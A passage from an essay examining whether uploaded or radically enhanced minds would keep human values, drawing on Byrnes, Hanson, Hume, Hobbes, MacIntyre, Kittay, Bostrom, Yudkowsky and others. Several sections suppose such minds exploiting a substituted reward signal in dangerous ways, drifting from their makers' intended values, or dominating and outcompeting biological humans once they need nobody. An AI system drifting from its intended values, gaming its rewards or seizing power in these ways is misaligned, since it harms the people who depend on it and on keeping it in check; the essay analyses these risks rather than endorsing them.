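*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers anatomical support for the two subsystems. It draws on recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons into thousands of types according to their active genes. The atlases show the greatest variety deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, which one estimated might contain as many as 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have far more neurons, but these are mostly the same types repeated with small local variations.

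Chen and Macosko compare how the number of types, T, grows with the number of neurons, N, using a power law:

T = c × Nᵇ

Here c is a constant and b sets how fast the number of types grows with the number of neurons. In the learning regions b is less than 1, so doubling the neurons adds relatively few types. In the steering regions they report that b is greater than 1, so doubling the neurons more than doubles the types.

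Their explanation is that a learning system improves when evolution adds more copies of the same parts, much as engineers improve a neural network by making it bigger. An innate reaction, by contrast, needs its own circuit. For example, swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and adjust for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error might choke before it learned.

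The argument is limited, because a region could need hundreds of cell types to run breathing, swallowing and body temperature without containing any circuit for compassion. The atlases only count cell types, and the cells come from mice. Their data fit Byrnes's theory well, but they would also fit a theory in which the hypothalamus supplies hunger and fear while love and fairness arise in the cortex. The paper is not independent support for Byrnes, since its acknowledgements credit him with inspiring the idea and helping during the writing, although the atlas data do not depend on him.

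Stimulation experiments bear more directly on motives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. Asterisk reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found a hypothalamic circuit in mice that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animals to seek company. So at least some social motives seem to involve the steering regions, though a burst of generosity during stimulation is very different from a lasting value.

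### A copied cortex with different rewards

If Byrnes is right, it would be a serious mistake to save computing power by copying only the learning subsystem and leaving out the hypothalamus and brainstem. Those parts can seem unnecessary for a mind without a body, since the learning subsystem holds the person's memories, language and skills.

He points to people he calls high-functioning sociopaths. In his experience, they understand honour and justice well enough to answer questions about them but are not moved by the answers. The learning subsystem would supply knowledge of what is right, and the steering subsystem's social drives would supply the motive to do it.

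Suppose engineers upload a woman by copying her brain's learning subsystem and replacing the rest with a program that rewards finished work. At first, her sick friend still seems important to her, because the copy includes what her brain had learned to value. But when she visits and the friend smiles, the program sends no reward, while every task she completes at work brings one. Over many days, the visits come to seem pointless and the work absorbing, though she can still explain why she used to go.

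Her intelligence would help her earn the reward in ways the makers had not thought of, some of which could be dangerous, so it would not protect her friend. Mandelbaum fears an upload with no motives, whereas on Byrnes's theory an upload could start with familiar motives and acquire alien ones as it learned.

Copying the steering subsystem may not be enough either. Chen and Macosko note that innate drives change in strength in response to puberty, body fat and dominance over others. A copy's drives would start out as strong as they were on the day of the scan. After that, their strength would depend on which bodily and social signals her makers supplied.

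### The exchange between Byrnes and lichdar

In 2024, Byrnes debated the role of the body with a commenter called lichdar on the online forum LessWrong. Byrnes had written a post comparing several hopes for a future with powerful AI, including the possibility of uploading unusually decent people and then making the uploads more capable. He reasoned that if humans can make good decisions at all, then in principle uploads of those people can too.

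Lichdar preferred enhancing living people or not building such AI. Lichdar wrote that love, caring and family are "part and parcel of the biological body". In lichdar's view, enhanced people who remained largely biological might change a good deal but would still value these things, while digital minds, under quite different pressures, would not.

Byrnes replied that people who have been quadriplegic all their lives can still love. He argued that a perfect emulation of such a person's brain, given similar inputs and outputs in digital form, would surely love too. He agreed that engineers could build a digital mind with nothing like human values, and claimed only that a perfect emulation of his own brain would have his values.

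Lichdar answered that a living being needs comfort and dies easily, so it has good reason to express love and receive care in return. A digital copy would immediately have different concerns, with less need for love and more interest in switching bodies. Lichdar asked whether a copy of Byrnes on a steady drip of cocaine, or permanently drunk, would still be recognisably him. Only the brain's inputs would differ, yet his values would probably shift. Lichdar added that organ transplants may affect memory and mood, and that the same person would have different values in a culture of cannibals than among the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect. Lichdar also argued that people prize heroism because life is fragile, and trust because others may deceive them. A copy might keep such values if its makers reproduced all the biological conditions, but nothing about a digital mind guarantees that they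 would.

The drug example baffled Byrnes. Cocaine and alcohol change people by changing how their brains work, so he took them as strong evidence that the mind comes from the brain. He said Lichdar's argument was like denying that a car's torque comes from its engine because the engine produces a different torque at the bottom of the ocean. Lichdar replied that this was the point, because nobody should move an engine into the ocean and expect it to behave as before. Byrnes had already said he did not plan to continue, and the exchange ended there.

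The two were partly answering different questions. Byrnes was right that drugs act on the brain, and a transplanted organ could likewise change someone's mood only by affecting the brain. But lichdar was right that an identical brain with different inputs can behave very differently. Byrnes implicitly conceded this by giving the emulation in the example inputs similar to the original's. Drugs also change several things at once. A drunk man who insults his brother may value him as much as ever, whereas years of addiction can change what someone lives for, but by then the brain is no longer identical.

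The quadriplegic example shows that love does not require the ability to walk or to feel one's legs, but it leaves open whether love depends on the rest of the body. Someone paralysed from the neck down still has hormones, a vagus nerve and a heartbeat, can still die, and usually depends on other people more than most of us do.

In the point about need, Lichdar confuses the reason love evolved with a person's reason for loving. Love may have evolved because it brought care in return, but a mother does not usually love her child in order to receive care. If a woman's affection were only a way of securing help, it would show restraint dependence and might not outlast her need. But if it comes from circuits that evolved because affection brought help, a faithful copy has those circuits and starts out loving the same people.

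### The first moment and a year later

Byrnes's case is strongest for the moment when the copy starts up, because a person's current values have to be stored somewhere and the brain is the only plausible place. Lichdar's case is stronger for what happens afterwards, partly because, in Byrnes's own theory, the brain never stops learning what to want.

A simple textbook rule for learning from reward makes this concrete. Let V be how good an idea seems, r the reward that follows it, and α the speed of learning. Each time the idea comes up, the brain updates its value:

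new V = V + α × (r − V)

If V starts at 1, α is 0.1 and no reward follows, V drops to 0.9, then to 0.81, and reaches about 0.35 after ten occasions and almost zero after fifty. If the reward continues at half its former strength, V settles at 0.5. Nobody knows what α would be for a value such as loyalty to a friend, or whether such a simple rule describes it, so loyalty might fade in weeks or last for decades.

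On Byrnes's theory, the outcome depends on what the makers copy and supply:

| What the makers provide | At the first moment | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole brain, with signals like those of her body | Her values | Her values, changed about as much as a living person's would be in the same circumstances |
| The whole brain, with few bodily signals | Her values, perhaps with strange moods and drives | Values that relied on those signals weaken, and others last |
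| The learning subsystem, with new rewards | Her values | Values shaped by the new rewards |

Even in the first row's case, values could drift, because an upload's circumstances would probably be unusual. Byrnes suggests that the balance between compassion and the wish for approval depends on when the social circuit has tended to fire. An upload who met people only when they came to ask her for something would nearly always meet them while they were thinking about her. Her wish for approval might then grow and her compassion weaken, even if the copy had no faults. *Social drives 1* also points out that another person's suffering is unpleasant to witness, so sympathy gives people a motive to look away. An upload who controlled everything she saw could look away very easily.

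### Robin Hanson's human uploads

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of uploads who stay psychologically human. It describes a future economy run by brain emulations, or "ems", most of whom live and work in virtual reality. They never have to be hungry, ill or in serious pain, but they still fall in love, gossip, compete for status and take pride in their work.

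Hanson's first reason is that an em copies a particular human brain and so inherits that person's habits of thought and feeling. His second is that brains are too complicated for anyone to redesign soon. Makers could copy a brain without understanding it, much as a company can move an old program to a new computer without knowing how the code works. They might find a few useful adjustments, comparable to the effects of drugs, but most random changes would do harm. Competition would therefore mainly select among human personalities, and employers would make huge numbers of copies of perhaps a few hundred exceptionally productive people.

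Hanson expects ems to remain psychologically human but to differ from us in their habits and values. He expects them to work most of the time and to accept practices that would horrify many people today, such as making a copy for a single task and ending it when the task is done. He also thinks poverty would push them towards the values of traditional farming societies, with more emphasis on duty and religion. He uses "human" to cover the whole range of attitudes found across history, so an em could count as psychologically human and still disappoint the person it came from.

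His second reason depends on the makers of ems not understanding how brains work. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes doubts that people can be uploaded without that understanding. He associates Hanson with the hope that they can, though he says he may have misread him. If Byrnes is right, anyone able to make an em would also know a good deal about how to change one. They could make it less lonely or make it enjoy work more, and competition would give them a reason to.

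Speed is a further problem, because Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain and would live through a subjective year in less than nine hours. If values drift over years of experience, an em that seemed entirely human in the morning could have had a year to change by evening.

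## The view that decency rests on weakness and the need for others

According to the third position, people treat one another well largely because none of them can do without the rest. A village shopkeeper, for example, gives honest change partly because his customers could go elsewhere, his neighbours would hear if he cheated, and he can't mend his roof alone. A faithful copy of his brain would keep whatever in his brain makes him honest, but it would not keep his need for other people.

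The argument begins with how little anyone can do alone. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, David Hume observed that nature has given people countless wants and slender means of meeting them. Someone who robs or deceives everyone she meets will soon have nobody to trade with, and nobody to bring her water when she has a fever. Most people have never been able to treat everyone badly without suffering for it, so they can't know how they would behave if they could. The argument doesn't require them to be secretly calculating.

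### Hume on when people need justice

Hume developed the argument in *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He used "justice" to mean mainly respect for property and promises. He claimed that people value it only because it is useful to society, and he tested the claim by imagining conditions in which it would be useless.

Justice applies in ordinary conditions, where goods are scarce but work can produce more, and where people favour themselves but can learn the advantages of fair dealing. Philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody now owns the air. If everyone cared as much about strangers as about themselves, nobody would need promises. And when scarcity is extreme, as after a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save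 them, whoever owned it.

Hume also made justice depend on power. He imagined rational creatures living among us, too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not owe them justice. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. He thought animals were in this position. He wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves in the same position towards the peoples they called Indians, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

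Hume also imagined a being that could preserve itself and reproduce without help. He thought it would be incapable of justice and would always put itself first. An upload who could repair and copy herself comes close to this. But Hume's being also had no contact with others and loved only itself, whereas an upload of an ordinary woman would remember her mother and could talk to anyone she liked.

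The consequences therefore depend greatly on who escapes from need. If everyone became an upload and computing power were plentiful, Hume's reasoning suggests that property would matter less and the other social virtues would flourish. But if one woman became a powerful upload while everyone else stayed weak and slow, they would be in the position of the creatures in his example and could rely only on her compassion.

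### Hobbes on equal danger

Thomas Hobbes gave compassion a smaller role. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are roughly equal in power because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. Fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one therefore incline people towards peace.

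In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes also considered what would follow without that equality. He reasoned that people give up their claim to rule everyone else only because they cannot enforce it, so someone with irresistible power would have no reason to give it up. Hobbes used this to explain God's authority, but the reasoning applies to anyone too powerful to resist. It does not imply that such a ruler would be cruel, and Hobbes imagined one who defended other people as well as ruling them.

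Safety might remove one motive for domination. Hobbes thought that people seek ever more power partly because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. An upload with backups in many places would have less to fear. But Hobbes also observed that kings who have made themselves secure then want fame, pleasure or admiration.

A simple sum shows how fear and need work together in someone who has no other reason to be honest. Let G be what she gains by cheating, p the chance that others find out, L the harm they would then do to her, and B the value of the help and trade she would lose. Cheating pays when

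G > p × (L + B)

Suppose G is 10, p is one half, L is 20 and B is 30. Her expected loss from cheating is 25, which is more than the 10 she would gain, so she stays honest. If backups reduce L to zero, the expected loss falls to 15 and she still stays honest. If she then comes to need people less, so that B falls to 10, the expected loss is only 5 and she cheats. Becoming hard to harm may therefore change little while she still needs other people's business. This calculation leaves out any concern she has for the people she would cheat.

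### Dependence as a teacher

Two more recent philosophers, Alasdair MacIntyre and Eva Feder Kittay, think dependence helps make people good as well as stopping them from behaving badly.

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre starts with children, who at first follow whatever desires they have. Other people have to teach them that what they want may not be good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains that adults still need this kind of help. When a woman acts out of character, her friends ask her why. To answer, she has to examine her motives and explain them in a way that makes sense to someone else.

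MacIntyre calls the relationships that provide such help "networks of giving and receiving". Bernacchio (2018) describes them as non-calculative, meaning that members don't keep track of who owes what. In a passage reprinted on the website For Work / Against Work, MacIntyre holds that people can acquire and exercise the virtues only by taking part in such relationships. The virtues would then have a sustaining dependence on other people as well as an origin dependence. MacIntyre accepts that the same networks give some people power to dominate others, so needing one another does not guarantee good treatment.

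In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) draws on her life with her daughter Sesha, who cannot speak or read and, at 40, needed help with everything. Sesha could not look after her mother in return, but Kittay writes that she "makes a gift of her joy and her love". Kittay objects to theories that treat morality as fair exchange between independent equals, because everyone begins life dependent and most people become dependent again. She also cites the philosopher Annette Baier's warning that a morality built on this pretence of independence and equality may produce people with "no interest in each others' interests".

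One of Kittay's examples is the comedian Richard Pryor, who told an interviewer that he had never felt able to trust anyone until he developed multiple sclerosis and had to rely on another person to cross a room. He called the disease the best thing that had ever happened to him. This is one man's account of himself, but it suggests that dependence can still change a person's character late in life. We can't know from it whether he would have stopped trusting people if he had recovered.

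### What an invulnerable adult would do

Suppose a woman with an ordinary upbringing becomes invulnerable at forty. Hobbes's and MacIntyre's arguments lead to different expectations about how she would then behave. A third possibility is that depending on others had already had its full effect on her character by the time she grew up.

| How dependence worked | At first | After some years | If she becomes vulnerable again |
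|---|---|---|---|
| It restrained her | She treats powerless people worse once she realises she is safe | Much the same | She behaves well again at once |
| It formed her character and still corrects her | No change | Her judgement and her care for others get worse | She recovers slowly, if at all |
| It formed her character and is no longer needed | No change | No change | No change |

Someone with real affections could also be restrained by her weakness and need for others. On Hume's account, she might stop respecting the property of people who can't resist her while remaining kind to them in other ways. MacIntyre's argument is most worrying for a mind that never depended on anyone, since it would have had no chance to acquire the virtues. It is less worrying for an upload of an adult, who depended on others as a child.

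### The needs an upload would lose and keep

An upload would not need anyone to cook for her or nurse her, but she would still need a great deal from other people.

| Need | What happens to it | Whom she depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Food, nursing and care in old age | Disappears | Nobody |
| A partner to have children with | Disappears, if copying herself will do | Nobody |
| Protection from violence | Mostly disappears if she has backups in several places | Whoever guards the computers |
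| Hardware and repairs | Remains | Chip makers and technicians |
| Electricity | Remains | Power companies |
| Legal standing, such as the right to own property and not to be deleted | Remains, and becomes more urgent | Courts, governments and voters |
| Company | Probably remains, because her brain is a copy of a human one | Friends, other uploads or perhaps her own copies |

The needs an upload keeps are mostly less personal than the ones she loses. Kittay points out that we all depend on farmers but rarely meet them, because we pay a middleman for the food. Someone who needs daily care has to live alongside the person who provides it. An upload's need for electricity is like our need for farmers. It gives her a reason to pay her bills, but she could do that indefinitely without learning to trust anyone.

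The technicians who run an upload's computer could pause her, copy her or alter her mind, which is more control than any nurse has over a patient. An upload without legal rights on somebody else's machine would herself be one of Hume's weak creatures. Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999), quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Kittay's critique of Rawls*, calls the independent individual a fiction created by men privileged enough to leave dependence to others. An upload who thought she needed nobody might be making the same mistake by overlooking the people who keep her computer running.

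Copying could make that independence more real. Hobbes's weak man has to persuade others to join him, but an upload could ally with her own copies, who might also work as her technicians, guards and lawyers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest blog post about Hanson's *The Age of Em*, warns that fast, copied uploads could take all the income that biological humans live on, and that those humans would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them. It also notes that if uploads lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson proposes, a few big bombs could destroy them all. Uploads would therefore have reason to keep the peace with anyone who had such bombs.

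Hume thought that rules of justice extend only as far as useful dealings do, first within a family, then among families, then among societies that trade. On this view, a community of uploads that made its own chips and electricity could be scrupulously honest among its members and recognise no duty to be honest with outsiders.

Speed would weaken the kind of correction MacIntyre describes. At the speed of Hanson's typical em, an upload whose biological friend took one minute to reply would wait almost 17 hours of her own time. She could do a lot of harm before her friend could question what she was doing. Other uploads could keep up with her, but her own copies would probably share her blind spots.

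### Kindness as a by-product of imagining other minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, explain the connection between kindness and need differently. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they begin with someone who winces when they see another person drop a rock on their own toe.

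Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that our ancestors had to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain much like everyone else's. People could therefore evolve to use their own brains as a template, guessing at another person's thoughts by pretending to be in their place. This pretence was not completely separate from their own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little. Yudkowsky and Soares think feelings that first served alliances, mating and family life then broadened into a more general goodwill. They call the first part of this account a guess and say the truth is probably more complicated.

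On this account, the need for allies explains why the mechanism evolved, but it works even in a person who needs no one. She winces at a stranger's crushed toe even if the stranger is no use to her. An upload would inherit the mechanism, whereas an AI trained from scratch has no humanlike brain to use as a template. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that concern for everyone, rather than just a few friends, owes a good deal to culture. They cite the role that Christian belief in human equality before God played in ending most slavery. An upload who lived for centuries among other uploads might still wince at a stranger's injury but lose the culture that supports concern for everyone.

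The template might also stop fitting. Hume gave an early version of the theory in *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. On his account, we form an idea of someone's feeling from their face or voice, and because they resemble us, the idea becomes so vivid that it turns into the feeling itself. Hume mentions resemblance of body as well as mind, and adds that similar manners, character or language make sympathy easier.

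An upload who has not been tired for fifty years might manage a team of biological people. She remembers tiredness and can see them yawning, so she knows they need rest. But when she imagines being in their place, she no longer feels the heaviness herself, and she may schedule another meeting. She could make up for this by asking them how they feel and believing their answers, as people already do with illnesses they have never had. But this takes more deliberate effort than wincing in sympathy, and she has to care enough to make that effort.

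In *Why Utility pleases*, Hume grants that we share feelings more easily when we have them every day, but he thinks everyone has at least the seeds of every passion. An adult who no longer fears the dark can still comfort a child who does. People who have never felt pain are a harder test than an upload because, unlike an upload, they have no memory of pain to draw on.

A more serious danger may be favouritism. An upload would resemble other uploads more than she resembled biological people, and her own copies most of all. If sympathy follows resemblance, she would feel most for her copies and other uploads, who would need it least. A body model that still made her hungry and tired would reduce the problem.

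### Caring for people who can give nothing back

People look after infants, sick animals and the dying, often making great sacrifices with nothing to gain. A defender of the third position can answer that infants may support their parents later and that neighbours admire a devoted nurse. These explanations work for some cases, but Hume chose examples they don't fit.

In *Of Self-love*, an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume describes a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies. If she had been acting for her own benefit, the child's death should have come as a relief. He also considers a man grieving for a friend who had depended on his protection. Self-interest can't easily explain that grief either.

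Hume also rejected the theory that people approve of virtue only because they could not survive outside society. He looked at cases where private and public interest differ, and found that people admire good deeds done in distant countries long ago, and even those done by their enemies. But he also found that people approve more strongly when their own interests are involved, so by his account an upload might lose some of her warmth towards people she no longer needed. Even if she still approved of generous acts, she might not perform them, since that is much harder.

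These examples are strong evidence against the idea that need merely restrains people. They are weaker evidence against MacIntyre's view, because Hume's mother had spent her whole life among people she needed and who needed her. Experiments that give people power or take away their company come closer to distinguishing the two views.

Hume thought even a very selfish person would have some concern for others. He asked whether anyone out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. For a rich and powerful upload, looking after humanity might be as small a sacrifice as stepping around a foot, and then even weak sympathy could be enough. The Europeans in his earlier example had the same human sympathies and had grown up depending on others, but they had a great deal to gain from the land and labour of people who could not stop them.

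## The view that people could shed bodily limits and endorse what they become

People who hold the fourth position expect radical enhancement to be like growing up. A ten-year-old may dread the idea that she will one day prefer conversation to climbing trees, but few adults want to be children again. They accept that someone who no longer gets tired, ill or old may come to care about different things, but they deny that this has to be a loss. She may understand her new values better than her old ones and endorse them on reflection. People who hold this view therefore need to show only that an upload could change her values for good reasons, not that her values would stay the same.

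### Bostrom on growing up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people). He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people alive now. He sets aside feasibility, risk and the effects on society, so he is not predicting that most attempts would go well.

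Bostrom imagines how the change might feel. At first the enhanced person has more energy, a clearer mind and a deeper affection for the people she loves. She joins a jazz band instead of watching television, and replaces weekends in the pub with old friends with time among new friends who campaign for political prisoners. At 170 she plays games that no ordinary human could follow, and she still works hard to help people who suffer misfortune. The story makes such a life imaginable, though her old friends might describe the change differently. It isn't evidence that enhanced people would be compassionate, because Bostrom chose to make her compassionate.

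Bostrom has a better argument for not trusting our first reaction. Children can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and we may be in the same position towards emotions that nobody has yet had. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Bostrom also considers a theory on which something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it were she perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with it. He admits that nobody meets that standard, but an unenhanced person clearly lacks acquaintance with enhanced life.

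He lists seven conditions under which someone would be most likely to remain herself through the change. An upload would meet some of them more easily than others.

| Bostrom's condition | Whether an upload would meet it |
|---|---|
| She gains capacities without losing old ones | Only if a body model preserves what her body let her feel and do |
| The change is gradual | Not at the scan, though later changes could be |
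| She freely and competently chooses each step | Only if she controls her own settings |
| She can still use her old capacities now and then | Yes, if she can turn her old limits back on |
| She keeps her memories and many basic desires | Yes at first, if the copy is faithful |
| She keeps many of her relationships | Hard if she runs a thousand times faster than her friends |
| The change fits her life story and her idea of herself | More likely if she had long wanted it |

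Bostrom doesn't think she has to meet them all. We don't demand as much of people who emigrate, change career or convert to a religion, and a baby changes far more than any of them in growing up.

The comparison with growing up is weak in one respect, because a child follows a path that billions of people have taken before her, with adults around who know roughly where it leads. She also depends on those adults, and MacIntyre thought such dependence essential to becoming good. Bostrom answers that a posthuman could still be vulnerable and dependent, or might be able to grow morally without being either. He counts that ability as part of emotional capacity, which leaves open how anyone would acquire it.

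### Choosing better chemistry

An upload's makers would have to simulate the brain's chemical surroundings, and some enthusiasts for uploading see this as an opportunity. They ask why the upload should keep the mixture of chemicals that her genes and history happened to give her.

Suppose a woman values trust and has tried for years to be less jealous of her husband's friends. As an upload, she could turn the jealousy down and behave as she has always wanted to, so the change would serve something she already cares about. Bostrom points out that people already meditate, exercise and struggle with their phobias for similar reasons.

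This view is harder to defend when changing a person's body chemistry also changes what she cares about. If a woman stops being jealous because her husband no longer matters much to her, she has lost her jealousy in a way she would once have hated. She would need some way to tell this apart from losing her jealousy while still caring about him. People on long-term hormone treatment offer some evidence about how far such changes reach.

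### Introspection as a safeguard

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on enhancing people with brain implants, centers on the claim that "value stability scales with introspection". AI developers can see little of what happens inside the systems they train, whereas a person can observe at least some of her own motives. As she becomes more intelligent, she learns more neuroscience and evolutionary psychology and notices finer differences in what she feels, so she should get better at catching and correcting an unwelcome change in her values. To protect this ability, the implant would repeatedly convert its computations back into ordinary brain activity, which she could observe through introspection.

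The essay uses "stability" in an unusual sense, to mean a person's readiness to take decisive action that secures a long period in which humanity can work out what it values, with as little interference as possible. It rates most people today poorly by that standard, especially when they have just gained power.

The essay also describes ways in which self-modification could trap someone. One patient found that an electrode in her brain aroused her, and she pressed its button so often that she neglected all her obligations. A trap like that at least makes a person ineffective, whereas someone who loses her sympathy for outsiders could remain competent, which makes her more dangerous. The essay offers no tool for traps nobody has foreseen. It recommends choosing people with long records of helping others and enhancing them in groups, so that one person's oddities count for less.

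Everyday experience offers some evidence that people can notice unwanted changes in themselves. One man who took an antidepressant reported that it improved his mood but drew him into pointless arguments, and he thought he had noticed only because he was unusually introspective. But noticing a change may not be enough to undo it. Someone with depression often knows exactly what she used to enjoy and still can't enjoy it. Nobody knows whether introspection improves as fast as an enhanced mind becomes harder to understand.

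### A brain whose parts fit together

Eliezer Yudkowsky also thinks better emotions would be worth having, but that people badly underestimate how hard they would be to get. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so changing one can disrupt the rest.

Yudkowsky's example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. Children with it are extremely sociable, talk fluently and lack the usual fear of strangers, though they may never learn basic arithmetic. Terrence Deacon, who studies the evolution of the brain, attributes some of this to the proportions of the cortex. The front is roughly its normal size but the back is smaller, so signals from the front, including social ones, have more influence than usual. If Deacon is right, an engineer could change how someone feels about strangers without altering the circuits that produce the feeling. Yudkowsky fears that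 an enhanced person's goals might shift in this way, gradually and without her noticing.

Brains are more resilient than this may suggest. They often recover from serious injury, and if one part changed gradually, the others would have time to adapt. Some changes might also preserve the balance between parts. If an upload's makers ran every part of her brain twice as fast, the parts would still work together, although her friends would seem to her to talk at half speed.

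A reader of Yudkowsky's argument objected more fundamentally that people's goals change all the time without technology, and that people are usually pleased with their new goals. Another reader replied that few people become sadists when their goals change, and that very few of those sadists have godlike powers.

In *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky uses change of sex to show that a change described in a few words can be very hard to make. Someone on a mailing list had talked about making a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself. The makers would have to remap the brain areas that sense and move the body, and a martial artist would need new reflexes. Those changes alone would not alter whom he was attracted to. Rewriting the rest of his brain at once would, in Yudkowsky's opinion, replace him with somebody else. Rewriting it slowly would require a series of working brains partway between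 the two, which evolution never selected for. The new woman might need to keep some of the man's old circuits to make sense of his memories, and she might not want to change back after a week, even if he had planned to.

A trans woman who commented on the essay objected that it treated gendered behaviour as wired into the brain from birth. She said that, in her experience, gender identity works like other social identities, and she compared changing it to changing religion. Another reader suggested that a brain might adapt by itself to a new body and new hormones, and that this might be close to what people usually have in mind. Both criticisms are fair. The example concerns an imaginary rewriting of the brain and is not evidence about people who transition.

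Yudkowsky's general point applies to other examples too. To remove jealousy, which sounds like a single change, the makers would have to decide whether the woman should still mind if her husband lied to her, and whether she should still be quick to notice.

### Why evolution has not done it already

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose sorting promising enhancements from suspicious ones by asking why, if the change is an improvement, we have not already evolved it. Without a good answer, we should suspect a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

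Some of the trade-offs that shaped the human body have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and for most of human history food was scarce, so a brain that burned more calories could have been fatal. In a rich country, its benefits might outweigh the extra energy it needs. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about drugs that keep people awake, because sleep does more than save energy and we don't fully understand its other functions.

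Another reason evolution may not have given us a desirable trait is that it favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is often not what people want. Sexual jealousy, anxiety and envy of other people's status may have helped our ancestors to reproduce while making them miserable. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Extra compassion might have harmed our ancestors by leading them to spare enemies who later came back, or to help people who never returned the favour. But we may welcome those effects today. If so, the fact that we did not evolve to be more compassionate is no reason to expect the drug to fail, though it could still have side effects that nobody has thought of.

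The remaining answer is that evolution could not make the change, or has not had time. It can't build silicon chips out of proteins. It can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse. A smaller appendix, for example, is more prone to infection, so natural selection may be unable to eliminate the organ. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent would need about 230,000 years to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population.

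An upload's makers would find such answers easily, since she needs no food and runs on silicon. But those same differences take her out of the conditions in which her other traits worked well together. As more trade-offs change, any one alteration becomes easier to justify, but people know less about how the alterations will combine.

### Agar on what enhanced people would stop valuing

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people should be allowed to enhance themselves to about the level of the best humans today, but no further. Blackford (2021) sets out and criticises Agar's argument in *Destiny and Desire*.

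Agar holds that some experiences are properly valuable to members of one species but not of another. He is especially concerned with transformative changes, which alter a person so much that she has reason to evaluate her experiences and achievements differently. For example, a woman who thinks far faster than anyone alive might lose all interest in the card games she plays with her father. She may be glad she chose enhancement, but it was a mistake by the standards she had when she chose it. Agar also worries that people who stopped ageing would lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love.

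Blackford doubts that all humans share a rich set of values, and points out that if they do, those values may include a wish to escape human limits. People also don't normally consider it a disaster when their values change. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that this will change what matters to them, because they already value being open to change.

But Blackford concedes that radical enhancement differs from these choices because nobody has met a radically enhanced person, whereas a medical student has met doctors. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard and compares enhancement to setting off on an adventure to find oneself, not to aspiring to a known role. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements and stopping regularly to take stock. He also wants to protect the empathy that holds societies together.

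This seems a good answer to the claim that people should never change so much. It is less helpful to the father, who still wants to play cards. Because his daughter is open to change, she may find her loss of interest acceptable, but he has also lost something without choosing to.

### Madness and crash space

The economist Eli Dourado argues in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* that uploads would almost certainly go insane, and so would not last long enough for any of this to matter. He says our minds are adapted to the Stone Age and already cope badly with desk work and sweets, and he puts the rate of severe depression in developed countries at 15 percent. In his view, life without a body would be a much greater change, and for every missing influence the makers restored, such as sunlight or exercise, there might be thousands they had never considered.

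"Almost certainly" is too strong. Even on Dourado's figure, most people have stayed sane through an enormous change of surroundings, and a good body model would make the next change smaller. His argument does give a reason to expect trouble in early uploads. But an upload's makers would notice if she began to rave, while they might miss the problem if she stayed calm, did excellent work and cared a little less about people each month.

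The novelist R. Scott Bakker worries about failures that are harder to see. His short story *Crash Space* (2015) appeared in a philosophy journal. In *crash space* (2017), he explains the title as a situation in which our ways of solving problems seem to apply but no longer work. We know almost nothing about what happens inside our own brains, so we rely on rules of thumb to understand ourselves and others, using cues such as a blush or a pang of guilt. These rules work as long as brains stay much the same. A new environment makes some of them fail, but a redesigned brain could make them all fail at once.

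If Bakker is right, introspection is a poor safeguard. An enhanced woman would introspect using habits that evolved for an unmodified brain. She might feel sure that she still loved her sister because thinking of her sister still brought a warm feeling, even though that feeling no longer had much effect on what she did. Defenders of introspection can reply that she would also have measurements of her brain and a better theory of how it worked. Those could help, but she would then be relying more on science than on introspection.

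The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who commissioned the story, describes a danger in controlling one's own emotions. Guilt can restrain people only because they can't switch it off. Someone who turned her guilt down in a reckless moment would then feel less guilty about turning it down further. A reader pointed out that the opposite could also happen. A strong emotion could lead someone to weaken her self-control, which would strengthen the emotion further.

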